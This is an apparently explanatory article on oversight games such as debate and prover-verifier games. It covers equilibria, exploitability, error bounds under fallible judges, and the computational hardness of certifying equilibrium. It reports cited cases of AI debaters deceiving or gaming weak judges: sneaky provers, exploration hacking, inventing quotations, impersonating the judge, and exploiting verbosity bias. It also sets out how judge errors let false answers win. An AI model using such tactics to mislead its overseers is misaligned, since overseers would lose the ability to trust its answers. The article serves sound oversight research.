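# Best responses and exploitability in AI oversight games: what adversarial testing can certify

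## Oversight games and the claim that training has reached equilibrium

An oversight game is a game whose rules and payoffs let a weak judge supervise stronger AI systems. The best-known examples are debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and the prover-verifier game, in which one system submits solutions and a weaker one checks them. Designers choose the rules so that honest play (giving correct answers and defending them by the rules) is the best strategy when every player plays as well as possible. Developers then train neural networks against each other under those rules and hope that they learn that strategy. A proof about the rules applies only to networks that have learned that strategy or come close to it.

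### Why a weak judge needs a game

People usually steer an AI system by demonstrating a task or by rating the system's attempts. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out that each method has limits. A person can demonstrate how to label a photograph. They can't demonstrate a backflip for an oddly built robot, but they can rate the robot's attempts. Neither method works for some tasks, because the person cannot recognise a good result even with an explanation.

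*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent may have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and picked the most surprising one to analyse, which an expert reading the finished paper could easily miss. A second AI system could point this out, but its criticism might be false, and so might the reply. The judge therefore needs a procedure that rewards the critic for finding real flaws and the defender for answering false accusations. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and a game is one way to set up the rewards.

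### One round of debate

Both debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who is a person or a model that imitates one, reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner. Nobody tells the judge the correct answer. The winner receives a payoff of 1 and the loser 0, so each debater's expected payoff is its probability of winning, and the two expected payoffs add up to 1. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because one side can gain only what the other loses. Subtracting one half from every payoff makes the sum exactly zero.

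Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a single debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides chose their moves well. After training, a developer can stop at the opening answers without running the rest of the debate.

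All of this depends on the idea that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat it as an empirical question and say it may hold in some settings but not in others.

### One round of a prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original prover-verifier game. The players face a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover, the more powerful network, sends a message, and the verifier answers after seeing both the image and the message. The trainers reward the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is true. In the paper's experiment, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look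 there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The players cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no, so this game, unlike debate, is not zero-sum overall.

A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it that the answer is yes when the correct answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of this when the correct answer is no.

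Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran a version with language models and grade-school mathematics. The prover gets a helpful or sneaky role at random and writes a solution. A smaller model, the verifier, sees the problem and the solution but not the role, and returns a score from 0 to 1. The trainers, who have the answer key, reward the verifier for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A higher score increases the prover's reward, but the solution has to be correct if the prover is helpful and incorrect if it is sneaky. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a variant in which a separate model solves the problem. A faithful translator then writes a convincing proof of that model's answer, while a sneaky translator, which receives the true answer, writes a convincing proof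 of a wrong one.

### Policies and equilibria

A policy is a player's complete strategy. In an oversight game, it is a trained network that produces a message for every question and every history of earlier messages. A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against that opponent. Two policies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. They form an approximate equilibrium when neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. On the scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 means that neither debater can raise their chance of winning by more than five percentage points by changing policy alone.

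Match results are weak evidence that players have reached equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock draw every game. If a draw scores one half, each earns 0.5 per game, which is what optimal players would earn on average. Yet either could earn 1 by switching to paper. Their match record doesn't show this weakness because neither has ever tried paper.

Equilibrium also does not by itself imply honesty. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and in when the players learn the problem. Reliable proof protocols are equilibria in only three of the eight. In one of those three, both players commit at the same time, and there is another equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover and neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium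 gives a complete and sound protocol only for the version in which the verifier commits first, before the problem is revealed. That version has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays a best response to it.

### What optimal debate can decide

Complexity theory measures how much a weak judge gains from strong debaters. The standard classes of problems all appear in one small game about a logical formula. Alice wins if the formula is true, and Bob wins if it is false. For example, the formula "at least one of x and y is true, and at least one is false" holds exactly when x and y differ.

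| Class | Who sets the variables | Question | Answer for this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Nobody: x is already true and y false | Does the formula hold? | Yes |
| NP | Alice sets both | Does some assignment satisfy it? | Yes: x true, y false |
| coNP | Bob sets both | Does every assignment satisfy it? | No: Bob makes both true |
| PSPACE | Alice sets x, then Bob sets y | Can Alice win whatever Bob does? | No: Bob copies her choice |

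P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that such an algorithm can check, here a satisfying assignment, and in coNP if every no answer does. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is deciding who wins an alternating game in which the number of moves grows with the formula. The order of moves matters in such games, because if Bob had to go first in the example, Alice would choose the opposite value and win.

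If the debaters' statements are the moves of the alternating game and the judge only evaluates the formula at the end, the judge's work takes polynomial time. Whether Alice can force a win is a PSPACE question, and optimal play answers it. Irving and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge exists for which optimal debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Such a judge can decide only problems in NP when checking a single system's answer with no opponent.

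Their example of counting primes shows what the debaters contribute. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of more than 10³⁰ numbers, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one half-count must be false too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half again, and after a hundred rounds one number remains. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and otherwise only adds and subtracts.

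But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. Debaters with limited computation can also meet obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that training can find it.

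The one experiment in the 2018 paper avoided that last difficulty. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. When two players chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. Both players were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The result therefore shows how strong players fare in this game, but not whether trained debaters would learn to play that well. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why self-play training should settle at optimal play. They described a cycle that might occur instead, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins.

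### Four claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline datacentre, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back a paper. The danger they concentrate on is sabotage, for instance through false results. The developer has trained the agent by debate and goes on training it during use. Four claims carry the argument:

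1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every approximate global equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a stated limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because sabotage would take more bad actions than it could fit into one run.

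*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for tending to justify a system after it has been developed, whereas established safety engineering uses safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism has some force against the claim that training has reached equilibrium, because a developer can do little to make that claim true once training is over.

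The claim that equilibrium implies few errors is largely mathematical. It concerns the rules of the game and assumptions about the judge, so a proof can support it for every network. The claim that training reached equilibrium concerns particular networks. Suppose two companies use the same rules and rely on the same theorem, but one stops training too early. The theorem is still true, but it does not show that this company's debaters make few errors. Pfau makes the same distinction in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, where theory covers behaviour at equilibrium and empirical evidence has to show that training reached it. A developer cannot establish that training reached equilibrium from a sample of good debates, because the equilibrium is between policies, as Buhl and colleagues specify, and the claim therefore compares each network with every policy that could have taken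 its place.

They break the claim into three parts. An efficient pair of models at approximate equilibrium must exist, training must have settled at a local equilibrium, and that equilibrium must also be an approximate global one. An equilibrium is local, roughly, if neither network can do better by changing slightly, and global if neither can do better by any change.

They would want a proof of existence. The sketch assumes prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The proof would have to show that the estimator needs at most polynomially more computation than the prover. Li and colleagues note that this protocol guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. Proving existence would therefore be of limited use to a developer, because training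 still has to find that reply.

The sketch offers two observations that a developer could use as evidence that training has settled at a local equilibrium: further training brings diminishing returns, and the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. Both are weak evidence. Diminishing returns show that this training procedure has stopped finding improvements, which is also true of the two rock players if neither ever tries paper. In a debate where one network plays both sides, the average payoff is one half at every stage of training, so the developer would have to measure progress some other way, perhaps through matches against earlier versions. The check on outputs relies on the same people whose difficulty in judging such outputs made the game necessary, so a debater that wins with persuasive falsehoods would pass it.

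There is even less evidence for the step from local to global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues cite weak evidence that algorithms can find equilibria in polynomial time when a table lists all the payoffs, but their game has no such table. They suspect that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, where a network avoids well-rewarded moves during training so that training does not reinforce them, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box in their diagram blank. They have no good evidence against the simpler possibility that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the networks' weights, gets stuck at a poor local solution. They also do not know how to guarantee that a network has explored its best options, which they describe as a major gap.

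Learning theory does not show that training has reached equilibrium. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that the theory establishes convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems, roughly those with a single valley to descend into, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say they have no formal guarantee of efficiently finding the equilibrium of a prover-verifier game with neural networks, and they settle for an approximate local equilibrium. In the forum version of the sketch, UK AISI says it strongly expects that evidence about exploration will require new techniques for examining a network's internals.

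One of the sketch's suggestions needs no such techniques. The developer freezes Alice's policy, continues training Bob against it, and watches whether Alice's reward falls. A large fall would refute the claim of equilibrium. A small fall could mean either that Alice's policy has no serious weakness or that the extra training failed to find one. To tell which, the developer would need to know Bob's best response and how much Alice would lose against it, which game theorists call exploitability. But Bob's possible policies include every way of answering every question after every history, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that none of them does much better than the one training found.

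## What exploitability measures and what it says about honesty

If someone found Bob's best response to Alice's trained policy, however hard the search was, they would know her exploitability. With some further assumptions, this would give an upper bound on how often her answers are wrong. The assumptions about the judge are the hardest to defend.

### Best responses and the value of the game

Write u(A, B) for Alice's expected payoff when she uses policy A and Bob uses policy B. Bob then receives 1 − u(A, B). The expectation averages over the questions, over any randomness in the networks' messages and over any randomness in the judge's verdict. Bob's best response to A makes u(A, B) as small as possible, and Alice's best response to B makes it as large as possible. The resulting payoffs deserve short names:

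floor(A) = the minimum of u(A, B′) over all policies B′

ceiling(B) = the maximum of u(A′, B) over all policies A′

The floor is what Alice still earns against her strongest opponent, and the ceiling is the most that anyone can earn against Bob. Alice plays optimally if her policy has the highest possible floor, and Bob if his has the lowest possible ceiling. In a finite zero-sum game whose players may randomise, the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling. That common number is the game value, v. Each player's exploitability is the distance from it:

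exploitability of A = v − floor(A)

exploitability of B = ceiling(B) − v

Neither can be negative, because no floor lies above v and no ceiling lies below it.

One player's exploitability depends on the game's value, v, which may be unknown. Suppose the strongest opponent holds Alice to a 60% win rate. If v is 0.62, she plays almost optimally. If v is 0.9, her exploitability is 0.3. When both debaters play under identical rules, neither has an advantage, so v must be ½. A proposer and a critic have different roles, so symmetry doesn't determine v in a game between them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) points out that computing the value is in general as hard as computing an optimal policy.

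### The equilibrium gap

The equilibrium gap avoids this problem. It adds up what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. Alice could gain ceiling(B) − u(A, B), and Bob could gain u(A, B) − floor(A). Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, call each of these amounts a player's regret. In the sum, u(A, B) cancels:

gap(A, B) = ceiling(B) − floor(A)

Adding the two exploitabilities gives the same result, because v cancels as well:

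(v − floor(A)) + (ceiling(B) − v) = ceiling(B) − floor(A)

Suppose Alice earns 0.60 against the strongest opponent, and the best response to her opponent Bob earns 0.65. The game's value, v, must lie between 0.60 and 0.65, so neither player's exploitability can exceed the gap of 0.05, even though nobody has computed v.

The gap and the ε of an approximate equilibrium differ by at most a factor of two. The gap is the sum of the two players' possible gains, and neither gain can be negative because a player can always keep the present policy. If the gap is at most ε, each gain is at most ε, so the policies form an ε-equilibrium. If each gain is at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε. One player's exploitability in an ε-equilibrium can be as high as 2ε, which happens when Alice earns ε less than the game value against Bob and he could change his policy to lower her payoff by another ε.

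The argument about gains also applies to games that are not zero-sum, such as prover-verifier games. These games have no single value to measure one player against, but how much each player could gain by changing strategy is still defined.

Published exploitability figures are not always comparable, because writers use the word for different quantities. Martin and Sandholm use "exploitability" for the whole gap. Timbers and colleagues call the gap NashConv and use "exploitability" for half of it. Here the word always means one player's shortfall from the game value.

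### Why a 50% win rate proves nothing

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to compute all of this by hand. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so by symmetry the game's value v is ½. An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of the scores for rock, paper and scissors, so we only need to check those three.

| Policy | Against itself | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
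|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 rock, 0.3 paper, 0.3 scissors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The 0.45 in the middle row is the mixed policy's expected score against paper. The policy loses when it plays rock, draws when it plays paper (adding 0.3 × ½ = 0.15) and wins when it plays scissors (adding 0.3). Two copies of this policy form a 0.05-equilibrium with a gap of 0.10, so the factor of two cannot be improved. The two rock players who draw every game each have an exploitability of ½, the worst possible.

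Every entry in the "against itself" column is ½ because any policy has a 50% win rate against a copy of itself in a symmetric game. This win rate therefore gives no information about how exploitable a policy is.

A developer learns more from matches against a strong opponent, but the results can still mislead. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker player with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and tested it against a near-equilibrium policy in a small game called Leduc poker. The A2C player lost 0.72 units a game. A best response would have won about 2.4 units a game from it on average, slightly more than from a player who picks moves at random. The near-equilibrium policy won less because it plays to avoid losing rather than to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

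In debates where the players have different roles, the win rate can settle at any level, and a steady rate does not show that learning has stopped. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one network to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution before a weaker judge. To see whether either was still improving, they matched saved versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Bob stopped making consistent progress after roughly 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, and the matches showed no clear cycles. This is better evidence that learning has stopped than a flat win rate, but all the opponents came from the same training run. A series of rock-paper-scissors players that always chose rock would pass the same test, even though paper beats every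 one of them.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a player is to beat. As Timbers and colleagues note, a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Limiting the opponent's computation when measuring exploitability would distinguish the two programs.

### From exploitability to the share of wrong answers

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a developer wants a limit on the share of wrong answers. In one form of debate, Alice answers a question and Bob replies after seeing her answer. If v(q) is Alice's payoff on question q under optimal play, her shortfall on q is v(q) minus what she earns there against Bob's best response. Bob sees the question and can choose his best response to each one separately, so Alice's exploitability is her average shortfall over all questions.

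Now assume that every wrong answer produces a shortfall of at least Δ. If a share p of Alice's answers is wrong, her average shortfall is at least p × Δ, since the other questions cannot contribute less than zero. If her exploitability is at most ε, it follows that

p × Δ ≤ ε, and therefore p ≤ ε/Δ.

With ε = 0.02 and Δ = 0.5, at most 4% of Alice's answers are wrong, because four wrong answers in a hundred, each lowering her payoff by 0.5, give an average loss of 0.02. If the developer knows only that the two policies form a 0.02-equilibrium, Alice's exploitability could be 0.04, so the limit is 8%.

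The derivation uses three premises:

1. Alice's exploitability is at most ε, measured against a true best response and over the kind of questions that she will meet in use.
2. Her shortfall is never negative on any question.
3. Every wrong answer costs her at least Δ.

If a policy can treat every question separately, no shortfall is negative, by the definition of v(q). But a real network uses the same weights for all questions, and the best network of a given size may do badly on some questions in order to do well on the rest. If v is that network's payoff rather than an ideal player's, Alice can do better than v on some questions, and those surpluses can hide wrong answers on others.

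Establishing that exploitability is low takes a lot of computation, because it requires computing a best response, but a developer can sometimes refute it with very little. By the same inequality, a known error rate puts a lower limit on exploitability, ε ≥ p × Δ. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the debate-trained network reached a peak accuracy of about 75% on held-out problems. If a wrong answer lowered Alice's payoff by 0.5 in that game, her exploitability was at least about 0.125, even if her progress looked flat. Much of this was probably inability, because the same network trained directly on the answer key reached only 77%. Exploitability compares Alice with an ideal player who solves every problem, so it does not distinguish a network that misleads the judge from one that cannot do the mathematics.

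Alice can have a good record against her current opponent and still be exploitable. Lechner and colleagues show this with a small game in which Alice picks one of two labels and one of two arguments. The first argument makes the judge announce the true label whatever Bob replies, and the second makes the judge repeat Bob's reply. Alice keeps her choice until she loses and then tries another. If she starts with the wrong label and the second argument, and Bob always replies with her own label, she never loses and so never changes. A random start leads to this a quarter of the time. Her expected number of losses is at most 1.5 over any number of rounds, but on average at least a quarter of her answers are wrong.

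Lechner and colleagues also prove a limit on wrong answers that does hold if the judge never errs. Whenever Alice gives a wrong answer, either Bob refutes it and Alice loses a round she could have won, or Bob misses a refutation and loses a round he could have won. The number of wrong answers is therefore at most Alice's losses plus Bob's avoidable losses. This is close to the bound p ≤ ε/Δ with Δ = 1 and the gap in place of ε. Because the limit depends on Bob's avoidable losses, the developer has to examine his play as well as Alice's.

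### What a wrong answer costs before a fallible judge

The premise about Δ depends mostly on the judge. Δ is the probability that a right answer wins under best play minus the probability that a wrong answer does. A judge who never errs gives Δ = 1 when every lie can be exposed. A judge who errs in a quarter of debates, whichever side is right, gives Δ = 0.5.

Purely random errors do limited harm. Suppose the judge reverses the verdict with probability η, regardless of what the debaters said. Every payoff u then becomes η + (1 − 2η)u. The order of the policies and the equilibria stay the same, but differences between payoffs are multiplied by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, a Δ of 0.5 falls to 0.4, and an exploitability of 0.02 allows 5% wrong answers instead of 4%. Buhl and colleagues expect such errors to average out over the course of training, and worry only about systematic ones.

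Two experiments from October 2026 suggest how small Δ could be with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about obscure scientific and technological developments. They selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When groups voted, with more confident participants' votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

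In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of debates when it accused the culprit and 59% when it accused the innocent suspect.

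The table shows what these rates would imply if they held under best play.

| Judge | Right answer wins | Wrong answer wins | Δ | Largest share of wrong answers at an exploitability of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 2% |
| Errs in a quarter of debates | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 4% |
| Groups on scientific topics, weighted vote | 65% | 35% | 0.31 | 7% |
| Individuals on scientific topics | 58% | 42% | 0.15 | 13% |
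| Individuals on detective stories, first speaker's answer | 63% | 59% | 0.04 | 50% |

The debaters in both experiments were language models following instructions and had not been trained against the judge, so these figures don't estimate Δ for a trained system. Better debaters might expose lies more clearly and raise Δ, or learn the judge's weaknesses and lower it. The last row is especially uncertain because Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so some of the difference may come from the stories. The table does show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the judge gets worse. An exploitability that gives a strong guarantee with a good judge allows half the answers to be wrong when the judge barely distinguishes truth from falsehood.

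Liu and colleagues designed the detective experiment mainly to test rhetoric. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding length or jargon, and the verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They applied the tricks to both right and wrong accusations. None of the four kinds of trick had a statistically significant effect on its own. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the 8.6-point shift is for rewrites already selected as likely to work.

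It is hard to know how much of this effect would remain in equilibrium, where both debaters would use whatever rhetoric works. The effects might cancel, but the experiment had no debates in which both sides used such rhetoric. An opponent could also point out the trick. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but only 30% of participants identified it.

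Rhetoric can eliminate the margin during training. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of Bob's criticism, he wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. If right and wrong answers both lose, Δ is close to zero and the bound permits any number of errors. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it made the criticisms too short to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think such exploitation of the judge is probably the default result of debate training without some restriction on the players.

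They also tested whether arguing for the correct verdict works with this judge. They froze Alice's solutions and used the answer key to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob made only slow progress, although he learned well when he only had to classify the solutions himself. A critic may thus know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to get the judge to reject it.

### An unexploitable debater can be wrong

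A judge's systematic errors change the equilibrium. In the prime-counting debate, Alice keeps splitting her count until the judge tests a single number. Suppose the judge mistakes one composite number for a prime. Alice can add one to the true total and, at every split, assign the extra prime to the half that contains that number. Bob then loses whichever half he challenges, because the judge confirms the false count if he follows it down to that number, and the count for any other half is correct.

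Alice does worse if she states the true total, because Bob can lead the debate to the same number, where the judge decides that she has left out a prime. On this question, the true answer has the largest possible shortfall and the false answer has none. Training that came closer to equilibrium would make Alice give the false answer more reliably.

To allow for such cases, let s be the share of questions on which some wrong answer costs less than Δ. On those questions Alice could be wrong every time, and on the rest the earlier argument still applies:

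share of wrong answers ≤ s + ε/Δ

With s = 5%, the 4% from the earlier example becomes 9%, and no reduction in exploitability can bring it below 5%. As in the primes example, s may be far larger than the judge's error rate on randomly drawn claims, because debaters choose which claims reach the judge. If a debater can choose from 100 claims on a question and the judge has an independent 1% chance of erring on each, the chance of at least one usable error is about 63%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures describe average claims, not the worst ones a debater could reach.

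Whether a false answer can survive depends on the direction of the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates cases where a judge endorsed a wrong answer from cases where it rejected a right one. Endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 experimental settings. These errors are the more dangerous kind here because they reward the answering debater for being wrong. The unrestricted critic produced the opposite pattern, getting almost every answer rejected, so the direction seems to depend on how forcefully each side has learned to argue.

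More judges help only if their errors differ. Carro and colleagues used instructions to give language-model judges a false belief about the debate topic. The accuracy of one such judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, so a debater defending the false claim would have won 92% of the time. In panels of copies of this model, a majority vote usually preserved the belief that most members had received, and going from three to seven members brought no significant gain. This case is artificial because the instructions introduced the error, but copies of one model are likely to share natural errors too.

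A judge who evaluates every single claim correctly might still accept a false conclusion. Buhl and colleagues describe an argument that uses one term in different senses in different subclaims. If the judge sees only the last subclaim, every step can look right. Some protocols let a debater expose the change in meaning by questioning the opponent about earlier statements, but the prover-estimator protocol in their safety case does not.

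Training finds such errors more readily when no one argues back. In a comparison run without Bob, Kenton and colleagues saw Alice's reward rise while the accuracy of her answers fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob present, her late-stage solutions did not contain such remarks. An opponent can therefore remove errors he can point out to the judge, unless the judge holds to them after hearing the objection.

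Judge errors also do damage before the debaters reach an equilibrium, while they are still learning what the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that an ideal pair of learners would master after d wrong answers with a faultless judge. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner can be forced to give a number of wrong answers proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k corrupted answers add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. The debaters here cooperate to find the truth, so the extra errors do not come from manipulation.

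### A truthful debater can be exploitable

Exploitability can also be high when every answer is right. Suppose Alice always answers correctly but cannot rebut a confident false objection, and the best opponent beats her in 30% of debates that she could have won. Her exploitability is 0.3. With Δ = 0.5, the bound allows up to 60% of her answers to be wrong, but her users would receive only correct ones. She still falls short of honest play as defined, because it includes defending the answer.

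Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. When they gave Alice a turn to reply, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness better, and her solutions became nearly as accurate as they were with the stronger judge and no reply.

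Beating Alice therefore does not show that she gives wrong answers. The developer has to look at which debates she lost. If her answer was right in most of them, the remedy is better defence or different rules, and the evidence against her honesty is weak. This check requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where a developer would want to use debate.

### Rare failures disappear in the average

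Exploitability averages over questions, so it weights failures by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. A debater who gives a disastrous answer to one question in a thousand, losing the full point, and answers the rest perfectly has an exploitability of 0.001. With ε = 0.02 and Δ = 0.5, the guarantee permits 400 wrong answers in 10,000 and doesn't restrict which ones.

A 4% limit on wrong answers overall does not limit the errors within a category that makes up less than 4% of the questions. If 3% of the questions concern datacentre security, every answer in that category could be wrong. A developer who cares about the category has to measure exploitability on it separately. An exploitability of 0.02 there would again limit wrong answers in the category to 4%.

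For this reason, Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with everything at risk. Within such settings, they assume that each remaining error has the worst consequence the system could cause, as if the system had chosen its errors deliberately. If a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, an exploitability of 0.02 offers very little reassurance, and even 0.0001 might be too high.

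## Why checking for equilibrium is computationally hard

To use any of the limits on wrong answers, a developer needs to know Alice's exploitability. Computing it requires finding Bob's best response. How hard that is depends on whether the game is specified as a table of payoffs or as a set of rules.

### Payoff tables and succinct games

A best response is easy to find when a table lists every payoff. If Bob always plays scissors in rock-paper-scissors, Alice picks the move with the highest payoff in her scissors column, which is rock. If Bob mixes his moves, she first averages the columns, weighting each by how often he plays that move. The work grows in proportion to the table's size, so a computer could do it even with thousands of rows and columns.

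A debate has too many possible messages for anyone to write down such a table. If Bob speaks only once and his message is 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of plain text), he has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, or roughly 10³⁰¹. The rules are far shorter, since they consist of a time limit, a speaking order and a judge who turns messages into a verdict. Such a game is called succinct, meaning that a short program or circuit computes the payoffs, although the full table may be exponentially larger.

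Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, study a kind of succinct game called a circuit game. Each strategy is a string of bits, and Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) compute the payoffs from the players' strings. A neural network running on a digital computer amounts to a very large circuit, so the definition covers games with a neural network as judge. Such a circuit can quickly compute the payoff for any one pair of messages, but there are 10³⁰¹ messages to compare.

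### The reduction from satisfiability

In Schoenebeck and Vadhan's version of the equilibrium-checking problem, the checker receives a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies, and a tolerance ε. It must answer yes if the strategies form an exact equilibrium, and no if they don't form even an ε-equilibrium. If they form an ε-equilibrium but not an exact one, either answer is acceptable.

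With two players, this problem is coNP-complete, which means that it is in coNP and that every other problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The problem belongs to coNP because every "no" answer has a short proof. If the strategies are not an equilibrium, at least one player can gain by switching to another strategy. Given that player and the better strategy, anyone can compute the player's payoffs before and after the switch and confirm the gain.

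To show that the problem is as hard as anything in coNP, Schoenebeck and Vadhan start from a standard coNP-complete problem. Given a circuit C that outputs 0 or 1, decide whether it is unsatisfiable, meaning that no input makes it output 1. They turn the circuit into a game:

1. Only Bob has a choice. He can pass and receive 0, or submit a string x and receive C(x).
2. Suppose that Bob passes. The checker has to say whether this is an equilibrium.
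3. If C is unsatisfiable, every string also earns 0. Bob cannot improve, so passing is an equilibrium.
4. If some string makes C output 1, Bob gains a full point by submitting it. Passing is then not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

A checker that correctly decides whether passing is an equilibrium for Bob therefore also decides whether C can be made true. For example, the earlier formula is true exactly when x and y differ, so Bob could submit "x true, y false" and receive 1, which means passing is not an equilibrium. With two variables he has only four strings to try, but with 300 he would have about 10⁹⁰.

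Allowing a larger error ε doesn't make the problem easier, because Bob's possible gain is either 0 or 1. A developer who would accept ε = 0.99, which is almost no guarantee, has to solve the same problem as one who insists on an exact equilibrium. Random errors by the judge shrink all differences between payoffs. If the judge reverses 10% of verdicts at random, Bob's possible gain is either 0 or 0.8, so the problem remains hard for every ε below 0.8.

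### A long argument that may contain one flaw

The same proof works for an oversight game. The judge asks Alice whether a formula with 300 variables is satisfiable. She can answer yes and give a satisfying assignment, which the judge checks by evaluating the formula. If she answers no, her argument is a list with one line per assignment, each stating that the assignment makes the formula false. Nobody writes the list out. Bob names one line, the judge evaluates the formula for that assignment, and Bob wins if the line is wrong.

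An ideal Alice wins on every question, so the game's value is 1. Suppose the real Alice's policy is to answer no to some formula. If she is right, every line is correct and Bob cannot win, so her exploitability on this question is 0. If she is wrong, Bob's best response is to name a faulty line, and her exploitability is 1. To find out which, the developer has to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

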